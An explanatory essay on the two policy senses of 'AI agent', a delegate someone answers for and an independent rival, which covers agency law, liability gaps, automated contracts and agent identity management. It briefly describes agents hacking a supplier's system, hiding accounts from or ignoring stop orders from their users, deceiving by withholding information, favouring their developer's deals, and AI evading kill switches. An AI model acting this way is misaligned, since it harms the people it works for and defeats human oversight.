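# Two meanings of "agent" in AI policy: a delegate someone answers for, and a rival to humanity

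## What does "agent" mean in AI policy?

AI policy consists of the laws, official guidance and company rules that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns "AI agents", systems that can take actions as well as answer questions, such as browsing websites, running programs, sending messages and spending money. Policymakers use "agent" in two senses. An agent may be a delegate, meaning software that acts for a person or firm that is responsible for the result. It may also be an independent actor, meaning an AI system with its own aims that could compete with humanity for control. Rules for delegates cover identity, permissions, liability and records, while rules for independent actors are meant to keep humans in charge.

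Both senses appeared in British policy within about a month in the autumn of 2026. On 30 October the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on "personal AI agents" through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the body through which they coordinate. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) sets out how existing law applies to such agents, which the regulators are preparing for more people to use. An early example is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats its release as a turning point. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled through a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Such software raises much the same questions as a human helper with the owner's credit card, including whether the owner agreed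 to a purchase and who pays if the helper gets it wrong.

Five days after the regulators' statement, Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) reported on an American paper about a very different sort of agent. The paper's argument is that the next big risk lies more in agents that never stop than in agents that go rogue on a task. The paper is not binding, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised a similar concern on 30 November. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that he told a parliamentary committee the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" with AI that could build itself without human control, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He cited research by the government's AI Security Institute, which had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete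 alone was doubling every eight months, and by February in under five. He said nations should rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham spoke of "systems" rather than "agents", but he was clearly talking about AI that could escape human control, not AI that orders someone's groceries.

Sometimes a single phrase fits either sense of "agent". *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported in October that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. "Unauthorised activity" could mean a shopping agent spending beyond its limit or an AI system breaking into computers on nobody's orders. A spending cap and a refund rule would address the overspending but not the break-in.

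### Where the word comes from

The delegate is an agent in the legal sense. Kolt quotes the standard American definition, from the 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent owes the principal loyalty. An estate agent selling a client's house, for example, is this kind of agent. Whether software can consent to anything is a puzzle for agency law, which determines when an agent's acts bind or burden its principal.

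Economists use "principal" and "agent" more loosely, for arrangements in which one party delegates economic activity to another, and they study what goes wrong. The agent usually knows more about its own conduct than the principal does and may exploit that advantage. A large literature on this "principal-agent problem" has developed since Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 paper on the theory of the firm. Calling it a problem assumes that the agent should have been serving the principal.

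Computer scientists have defined "agent" without reference to a principal. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the term in AI to a 1973 paper on a model of computing. That paper described an "actor" as an active agent that plays its role on cue. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook gave a more demanding definition, in which an agent operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists over time, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals. Gerhard Weiss's 1999 textbook reduced this to taking input from an environment and producing actions that affect it, usually without a fixed end. A robot vacuum cleaner meets Weiss's definition whether or not anyone owns it.

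Also in 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion covers systems that run on their own, respond to their surroundings, take initiative and interact with other agents. The stronger one adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, which bring philosophical questions into the definition.

Philosophers in the analytic tradition have tied agency to intentionality, the capacity to direct mental states at things in the world. Timaite and Castelle (2025) use John Searle as their example in *Agents without Agency*. Searle held that a machine could think only if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that manipulating symbols by following rules was not understanding. Daniel Dennett offered a much looser test, under which it makes sense to treat something as an agent if crediting it with beliefs and desires helps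 predict what it will do. By this test, cats and countries can both be treated as agents.

AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm, mostly need only the relaxed version because they worry about behaviour. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes intelligent agency as an extremely powerful force. He argues that if people build agents much more intelligent than themselves and get the objectives wrong, those agents would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans, because power is useful for almost any objective.

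In law, someone is an agent because they serve another, while in AI safety, something is an agent because it pursues goals, whoever the goals belong to. The psychologist Stanley Milgram took the first sense to its extreme. In his experiments of the early 1960s, volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks to a stranger because an experimenter told them to. Milgram called this obedient state "agentic". People in it see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. Milgram's agentic person is therefore a tool, which is what the historian Yuval Noah Harari says an agent is not. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) quotes his claim that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent" in order to disagree with it. By "agent", Harari means something that makes decisions, has new ideas and could take power away from people.

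### Whom it serves, and how much leeway it has

Most of these uses differ in whom the agent serves and how much leeway it has to act without instructions. Human agents cover nearly every combination. A customer service agent works for an organisation and follows a script, while a secret agent works for one with hardly any supervision. An estate agent sells a house on the client's terms, a talent agent finds work for the client, and a free agent works for nobody else. AI systems vary in the same two ways.

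| Whom it serves | Little leeway | Much leeway |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation | A support bot that handles customers' queries with a fixed set of tools | A "remote worker" that does a whole job, across many projects and programs |
| An individual | A chatbot that can look things up but changes nothing | An assistant that writes software or books travel for its user |
| Itself | (none) | A program that keeps its own memory and runs on without human input |

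The corner for agents with no principal and little leeway is empty because leeway here means freedom to act without a principal's instructions, and an agent with no principal has complete leeway. The other corners raise different worries. People worry about whether the support bot is reliable, whether the chatbot flatters its users, and whether the remote worker will take their jobs. The assistant raises an old problem from economics, that agents may serve their principals badly. The program that works for itself alarms AI safety researchers most.

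Much of the technical literature covers only leeway. Bent complains that "agent" has become too dilute to be useful, and she cites two papers from one prominent AI conference that both have the word in their titles. One describes a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions together, and the other describes programs that learn to play hide and seek by trial and error. Tests of "agents" therefore measure different things, which makes results hard to compare or reproduce. Companies and journalists add their own definitions. Bent fears that lawmakers will write rules around an obsolete or incomplete definition.

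As a remedy, she proposes that a system count as an agent only if it has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursues goals through several planned steps, and keeps an up-to-date record of the state of things to inform its decisions. A simple chatbot does not meet these requirements. Systems that do are then rated on five dimensions: how sophisticated their interaction with the environment is, how complex their goals are, how consistently they operate over time, how well they learn, and how autonomous they are.

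This would be an improvement for engineers, but for policy it leaves out the grid's other question, as Bent's own ratings show. She gives the same middle rating for autonomy to a personal assistant that makes calls on its user's behalf and a standard robot vacuum cleaner. An imaginary AI scientist gets the top rating on all five dimensions, and its ratings would be the same whether it worked for a university, a criminal gang or no one. Bent does mention a scheme that covers the missing question. Richard Whitt, writing for a nonprofit advocacy group, paired "agenticity", how well a system achieves complex goals with little supervision, with "agentiality", how far it has real authorisation to represent its user. Bent cites the pair as a sign of confusion, and the two words are easy to mix up, but the distinction between them is the one lawmakers need.

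Timaite and Castelle reject the scale. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people grant or withhold, not a quantity inside a machine, and that this status goes together with holding someone to account. They also argue that loose talk of "increasingly agentic" models can benefit the companies that make them, because the public may come to blame the software instead. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a firm describes its product as an agent in the independent sense. The argument has less force against a fear like Burnham's, because whether people can switch a system off depends on the system and its surroundings, not on the status anyone grants it.

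### A tool or a separate species

People disagree about whether AI could become an independent actor at all, which makes the double meaning more harmful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case against thinking of AI that way. The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" in their sense of the word. They object that both utopian and dystopian forecasts tend to treat AI as "a separate species", and they reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

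Narayanan and Kapoor argue that after a laboratory improves a model, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and people can intervene at each one. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that benefits and harms arrive when somebody deploys AI, so policy should concentrate on deployment. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For that reason, Burnham's tipping point hardly figures in their original essay. They do not believe that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans in nearly every field of thought.

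Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, regards self-improvement as a crux of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he has mostly talked past them. The dispute continued in 2026, when *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular because people, including the essay's own author, want it to be true.

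The normal-technology argument is weaker when applied to agents. It relies on AI spreading slowly from laboratory to society because people have to act at every step. An AI system that can open accounts, write its own tools and hire help takes some of those steps itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that banks, employers and courts still decide what such a system may do, and that policy should keep it that way. That may well be right, but the outcome then depends on how much people choose to hand over to AI systems.

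Narayanan and Kapoor say in *At a glance*, an index of their essays, that they lead a team working on how to evaluate AI agents, and they list a February 2026 paper on agents' reliability. This is consistent with their view, because the agents they test are products that carry out tasks for users. Companies now sell such agents to millions of people, but that does not show that AI has become an agent in Harari's sense, and even a perfect record of grocery orders would not show that it never will. Confusing the two senses can cause harm in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, since its harms would then be familiar ones, such as inequality. If they are wrong about AI being normal, a government that had perfected its refund rules would have prepared for the wrong problem.

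### Delegated agents, rivals and successors

Separate names help distinguish these meanings. A *delegated agent* is an AI system that acts for an identifiable person or organisation, its principal, whom others expect to answer for what the system does. *Delegated agents in practice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, coined the phrase with a similar meaning, for agents designed to act on a person's behalf. A *rival AI* is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues its own aims and could take control away from humans. A *successor* is a rival AI that would replace humanity as the dominant kind of actor, an outcome that some people fear and a few welcome.

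A rival needs both the aims and the means. A hobbyist's program that runs all night with a memory file and no instructions may serve nobody, but it doesn't threaten anyone's control of anything. The agents in the top two rows of the grid, from the support bot to the remote worker, are all delegates, however much leeway they have.

Autonomy alone therefore does not separate a delegate from a rival. Google's security engineers include both autonomy and service in their definition of agents, which take "autonomous actions to achieve user-defined goals" (quoted in Willison 2025, *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*). Kolt borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to decide almost everything else, from what to sell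 to how to advertise it. Kolt asks whether it may use any platform it likes, when it must report back or seek consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who is liable if someone gets hurt. These are questions about a delegate, because the user set the goal and supplied the money. If the agent then hid its accounts from the user, or kept trading after the user told it to stop, it would no longer be clear whom it was working for, even though it might have no more autonomy than before.

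## Who answers in law when an AI agent acts for someone?

When a human agent exceeds their instructions, agency law determines whether the deal is binding and who pays. Suppose a firm tells its office assistant to buy up to $500 of supplies, and the assistant orders $900 worth. The supplier wants to be paid, but the firm objects that it never agreed to spend that much. The outcome depends on what the firm told the assistant, what the supplier had reason to believe, and what the firm did when it found out. The same questions arise when an AI agent places the order, but the law lacks answers to some of them.

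### The rules for a human buyer

The assistant becomes the firm's agent when the firm asks her to act for it and she agrees, even without a written contract. Her power to commit the firm depends on her authority.

Actual authority covers whatever the office assistant can reasonably understand the firm to want from what it has told her. Some of this authority is express, such as the instruction to spend up to $500. The rest is implied, because no instruction covers everything. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has to send a document overnight for no more than $100. Because the instruction doesn't name a carrier, the agent may choose one at $95 over one at $75 if the cheaper service has had problems lately. Similarly, the office assistant may pick the brand of paper, but she can't reasonably read $500 as $900.

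Under the rule of apparent authority, a firm that leads an outsider reasonably to believe that someone may act for it has to honour the deal that person makes, whatever private instructions it gave that person. A firm that had paid the assistant's earlier $900 orders without complaint, or had introduced her as its head of purchasing, would probably owe the money. The supplier's belief has to come from something the firm did, so the assistant's own assurance that she had authority would not be enough.

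The firm can also approve the order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If it learns what happened and uses the supplies anyway, it has accepted the whole order and can't limit its approval to the first $500.

The assistant also owes the firm obedience and loyalty. Obedience means following its lawful instructions and staying within her authority. Loyalty means acting for the firm's benefit rather than her own. Kolt lists what the *Restatement*'s duty of loyalty forbids: profiting personally from the deal, helping the other side, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or secrets for anyone else's purposes. Choosing the supplier because it paid her a commission would be disloyal even at $499, and overspending would be disobedient even if she meant well.

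The assistant then has to answer for the overspend. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent who spends $150 on a $100 budget has to pay the extra $50, so the assistant would owe the firm $400. If the firm never had to honour the order, the supplier can claim against her instead, because a person who says she is acting for someone else implicitly promises that she has the authority to do so. In both cases, the party that loses money can sue a human being who has money of her own.

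### When the buyer is software

Now the firm gives the same job to an AI agent, which commits the firm to paying $900. This is plausible, since Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

Under the official commentary on the *Restatement*, a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal in law, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later, and that the commentary cites only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. Scholars are still divided. Some think a business that uses a computer as it would use an employee should face the same rules, while others think the resulting relationship would be unrecognisable as agency. Samir Chopra and Laurence White think the case for applying agency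 law grows with the software's autonomy. Kolt uses agency law as a source of ideas about AI, not as the law a court would apply.

Whatever the theory, the AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. It can't owe a duty, and it has no assets with which to repay the $400. The firm and the supplier therefore don't have the claims against it that they had against the assistant, and the loss has to fall on the firm that deployed the agent, the developer, the supplier or somebody else.

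| What happened | Human assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The firm gave the supplier good reason to trust the buyer | The firm owes $900 and can claim $400 from the assistant | The firm owes $900 and can only try the developer or whoever sold it the agent |
| The supplier had no such reason | The firm owes nothing, and the supplier can claim against the assistant | Unsettled. The firm may owe $900 because the program was its tool. If not, the supplier has nobody obvious to claim from |
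| The firm found out and used the supplies | The firm owes $900 | The firm owes $900 |

The difference is greater when an agent injures an outsider. An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But this automatic liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong. A program can't commit one, so the liability doesn't apply when a program causes the injury.

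Applying agency law anyway could make matters worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observes that a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control they have over it. Operators of AI programs could therefore avoid liability by failing to control them. Kolt also quotes Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful just where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. Some lawyers prefer to compare an AI agent to a dog, whose owner is liable if it bites, and a few would let AI systems own assets from which to pay damages.

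### Information, authority and loyalty

Agency law is still a good guide to what can go wrong, even if it can't hold the software liable. Kolt takes three problems from agency law (information, authority and loyalty) and asks how each would apply to an AI agent.

The firm can't easily tell before hiring a general-purpose AI assistant whether it is any good at purchasing, or afterwards whether it got a good price. Human agents have to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know, or should know, their principal would want. Kolt asks what it would mean for an AI agent to "know" something, which is an open scientific question. He adds that AI systems can already deceive people, sometimes by strategically withholding information.

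The authority problem is that instructions are never complete, so a human agent has to work out what the principal would want and sometimes ask. Kolt discusses a proposal to train AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to check. An agent that had asked "The cheapest suitable basket costs $900, shall I buy it?" would have prevented the dispute. But an agent that asks about everything saves no time. Riedl and Desai show how hard it can be to judge what the user wants. An agent sent out for eggs might reasonably assume that it should buy them at the best available price, but if bird flu has just pushed up prices, the user might prefer no eggs to expensive ones.

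An AI agent with no interests of its own can still be disloyal to its user by serving the interests of the company that built it. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that built the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within budget, and the user never hears about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

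Riedl and Desai think AI developers have overlooked this problem. Developers mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they have thought hard about incomplete instructions, which resemble the problem of implied authority. But the standard picture of an agent in computer science includes only a user and a program. It leaves out third parties and any interest behind the program that competes with the user's. Riedl and Desai would add a duty of loyalty to the user and a duty to tell third parties whom the agent is acting for. A supplier needs this information to decide whether to trade and to know whom to pursue if the bill goes unpaid. Digital credentials that name the principal are one way to provide it.

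The same problems multiply when an AI agent hands part of its job to another. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to have consented, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. If an AI purchasing agent starts a second program to compare prices, it is not obvious whether that program is a subagent, or whether it should report to the purchasing agent or to the firm.

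Kolt is less hopeful about the usual remedies. Principals pay human agents for good work and dismiss or sue them for bad work, but money doesn't influence software unless somebody designs it to seek money. Oliver warns that such a design would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Financial incentives also wouldn't fix incompetence, which is often the problem. Monitoring has limits too, because an employee who has to watch an agent make every purchase could just as easily make the purchases.

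Kolt therefore proposes to allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. This is more useful than asking who was in control, although it doesn't always identify a single party. In the $900 case, the firm could have put a $500 limit on the payment card, and the developer could have built in a check against the budget. A principal is liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He also doubts whether the law should keep its usual limit to foreseeable harm, because AI agents' behaviour is so hard to predict.

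### Contracts without a legal agent

The supplier's lawyer probably wouldn't start with agency law, because American law has had rules for automated purchases since the early days of online shopping. Those rules don't require the software to be anyone's legal agent.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no one knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect just because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable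 to the person to be bound".

The word "agent" is misleading here. Under the official comments on UETA, the program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. On that view, the AI purchasing agent is more like a fax machine than an office assistant. The $900 order came from the firm's own equipment, so the firm owes $900. The supplier doesn't have to show that anybody had authority to place the order, and the $500 limit the firm set for its software doesn't affect the supplier's claim.

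This simple answer is probably right for most purchases, because the firm chose the software and could have limited its spending, but it has two weak points. E-SIGN assumes that the program's action is attributable to somebody but leaves other law to decide when. And UETA was written for programs that followed preset instructions. It anticipated that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

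The firm might plead mistake instead. Under UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to correct the error. This rule protects a human who types 100 instead of 10 on a website, but it doesn't clearly protect a firm whose own program made the error. Ordinary contract law may help if the supplier had reason to know of the error, but a $900 bill for office supplies is unlikely to raise suspicion.

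In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew and believed, since the program did only what he had written it to do. They found that he had not known of any mistake and refused to undo the trades. That method seems hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its decisions in advance.

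Online terms bind consumers partly because they had notice of the terms and clicked to agree. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, says it is unsettled whether a consumer has received notice and given informed consent when only the consumer's AI agent has encountered the terms. UETA can establish that a contract exists without settling what the consumer agreed to.

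### "The AI did it"

A company might still try to blame the software. Air Canada came close to doing so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. That was wrong, and the chatbot had linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the correct policy. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

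The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In its view, the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

*Moffatt* has become the standard case on AI agents, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information on which a customer relied. The chatbot didn't buy or sell anything, so the decision leaves open whether a company must honour a bargain that its AI agent made without permission. It does show that a judge is unlikely to accept a company's attempt to disown its own software.

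A German court ruled similarly in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

California has put this principle into statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They keep their other defences, such as disputing causation, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blaming another company. The law creates no new liability, so a claimant must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong. If the firm in the example sued the developer in California over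 the extra $400, the developer couldn't argue that the agent had caused the loss autonomously, but it could argue that the firm had set the budget incorrectly.

Srinivasan (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that AB 316 assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. When agents from several firms interact, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused the harm. She wants lawmakers to require records that make actions traceable before the courts have to improvise. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, describe a white paper from Stanford's centre for legal informatics that argues for AB 316's starting point, that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

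Other states have ruled out AI systems as defendants or property owners by denying them legal personhood. Idaho enacted a law in 2022 under which artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for a list of things that includes AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather. The Idaho and Utah lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about rivers acquiring rights as about AI acquiring them. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, deals only with AI and would go much further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and make humans and organisations responsible for the harm AI causes.

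Banning personhood prevents a company from shifting blame to a machine that can't pay. It doesn't settle which company should pay instead.

### Gaps for developers

The $900 order is an easy case in one respect, because the firm chose to use the agent and got something for its money. The company that built the underlying model is less directly involved. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Weil (2026) had reached much the same view in October in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

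Suppose the agent in the example finds nothing suitable for $500 and, to stay within budget, breaks into the supplier's ordering system and lowers the prices. A person who did that would have committed a crime. But the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, as *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains, and neither the firm nor the developer intended a break-in. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that even if an agent does something for which a person would go to prison, it may turn out that "no one could be liable".

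The supplier can still sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent, but it has to show who was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) names four candidates: the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Deciding among them is even harder if the agent runs on an open model, which anyone can download and alter. The supplier would also need evidence about how the system works, most of which belongs to the companies it is suing.

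Harm can also occur before there are any customers. Stanciuc mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its models sent the police a fake tip during testing. Product law fits this case poorly because the company hadn't sold anything yet, although there was only one company to ask about it.

Herbosch (2025) gives the best reply to these worries in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*. He thinks that lawyers tend to overestimate how much a new technology differs from older ones, and that today's AI agents resemble ordinary products. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through its prices. It can therefore usually avoid harm at the lowest cost, and should usually be accountable when harm occurs. Users should answer for harm when they understood the risk and went ahead anyway, as when a doctor relies on a chatbot's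 diagnosis instead of medical expertise.

Under negligence law's Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a safeguard against break-ins costs $1 million and the expected harm without it is $3 million, the developer should have installed it. If the safeguard costs $5 million, the developer could leave it out without being negligent, and the supplier would bear its own losses.

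Causation is harder to prove, because even a carefully built agent may sometimes break in. Herbosch borrows a solution from medical malpractice. When nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved a patient, courts may award damages for the lost chance, calculated as the total harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor's error caused it. If the break-in cost the supplier $40,000 and there was a 30 per cent chance that the developer's carelessness caused it, the supplier would get $12,000.

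Herbosch also finds a weakness in product law. American courts hold makers strictly liable, without proof of fault, for manufacturing flaws such as a faulty sensor. They judge design flaws more leniently, asking whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Harmful AI behaviour usually results from training, which courts are likely to class as design. Herbosch would treat poor training data more like a manufacturing flaw, making the developer strictly liable.

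Herbosch still wants the law to change. He calls for "recalibration" and accepts that victims who can't prove causation now bear the loss themselves. Rossini and Weil see gaps in the law, while he sees rules that need adjusting, but all three want the law to put more pressure on developers than it does now. Herbosch differs mainly in opposing a whole new legal regime and in worrying that too much liability would discourage useful inventions. Writing in December 2025, he allowed that more fundamental reform may become necessary if AI continues to advance quickly.

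Product liability law is also of limited use in the original dispute, because American courts generally don't allow claims under it for purely financial losses. If an agent simply overspends by $400, the firm's claim against its vendor depends on their contract. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to claim for defective commercial AI, but only individuals can claim under it. The EU also proposed, then withdrew, a separate directive on AI liability that would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

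Two proposals in the US Congress would place liability directly on developers. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The supplier in the example would much prefer Trahan's draft, because the supplier wouldn't have to work out what counts as reasonable care at an AI laboratory.

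Neither bill would help much if the harm were too large for any company to pay for. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the event is inadequate for the most advanced AI and "in certain respects perverse". Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models might do, but a company that expects to be sued over what it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating the risks properly.

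### AI that refuses to break the law

Another way to act in advance is to build the agent so that it won't break into the supplier's system. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), takes this approach. It is one of 21 peer-reviewed articles on governing AI agents that Raji and Bashir selected for their 2026 review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law. If the firm told its agent to hack the supplier, the agent should refuse, and it should also avoid hacking to carry out an innocent instruction. They are most concerned about high-stakes uses, above all in government, and about core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Human officials and employees sometimes refuse illegal orders because of their conscience or the risk of prison. A perfectly obedient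 AI agent would follow those orders, so a government that replaced its staff with such agents would lose that check.

The proposal fits agency law well. A human agent has to obey only lawful instructions, and Riedl and Desai stress that a principal's authority never overrides the law. Software can't be personally punished as a human agent can, so O'Keefe and colleagues want to design it to obey the law. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few rules into computer code. Current AI models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language, so the agent could apply a much broader set of laws without that translation.

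The authors would also have the law impose duties directly on AI agents. They argue that this wouldn't amount to legal personhood, because an AI system could have duties without having rights or owning anything. A court in Idaho or Utah might reject that distinction and regard anything with legal duties as a person.

Requiring AI agents to follow the law also raises practical problems. Lawyers disagree about what many laws require, and an agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be of little use. An agent that followed every law under a brutal government would do brutal things. Developers already train their models to refuse many harmful requests, but Riedl and Desai point out that malicious users can run models without that training on their own machines. A legal duty to use law-following agents would bind ministries and large companies much more reliably than criminals.

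Even so, the proposal would prevent the break-in, while damages can only be awarded afterwards. It would help the firm with the $900 bill much less. Spending too much on office supplies isn't a crime, so a law-following agent might well place the same order, and the firm would still have to pay.

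## How are an AI agent's identity, permissions and records managed?

The firm in the office-supplies example could have avoided the dispute by preventing its agent from spending more than $500. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions isn't enough, because a language model can misread an instruction or lose track of it. The firm needed separate software to block any larger order. Companies already use such software, known as identity and access management, to control which employees can open which files or approve which payments. They are now adapting it to AI agents.

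An AI agent's identity, permissions and records often start from a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how companies tend to mismanage these accounts. A developer creates one, leaves its password in a configuration file and gives it permanent access that nobody reviews. An agent with such an account is riskier than an ordinary program because it chooses its actions as it runs, based on material its developer never saw, and can hand work to other agents.

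In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a company that gives its purchasing agent an old service account with broad powers. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has renewed contracts at outdated prices, skipped competitive bidding and changed suppliers' bank details. No named person is responsible for the agent. The evidence consists of chat transcripts, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which clearly shows what happened.

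### Why a borrowed login hides who acted

Many people simply give the agent their own password. Suppose Maria, a firm's office manager, lets its AI purchasing agent log in to a supplier's website as her. The supplier's record will show that Maria ordered $900 of supplies at 10:14. The record would look the same if she had placed the order herself or if someone had stolen her password, so the firm can't tell from it whether to speak to Maria, fix the agent or report a crime.

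*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that shared passwords create gaps in accountability. These gaps matter most in fields such as finance and health care that depend on "non-repudiation", the assurance that people can't credibly deny what they did. Maria could deny the $900 order, perhaps truthfully. The agent can also do everything she can do on the site, including things unrelated to office supplies. Running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account causes the same problems.

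The remedy is for the agent to prove that it is acting for Maria while remaining distinguishable from her. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, calls this delegated authority and contrasts it with impersonation. Agents that work through a browser, as Operator did, are hard to fit into this scheme because they click on buttons meant for people and so bypass the controls that companies have built for software.

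### Registering an agent and proving its identity

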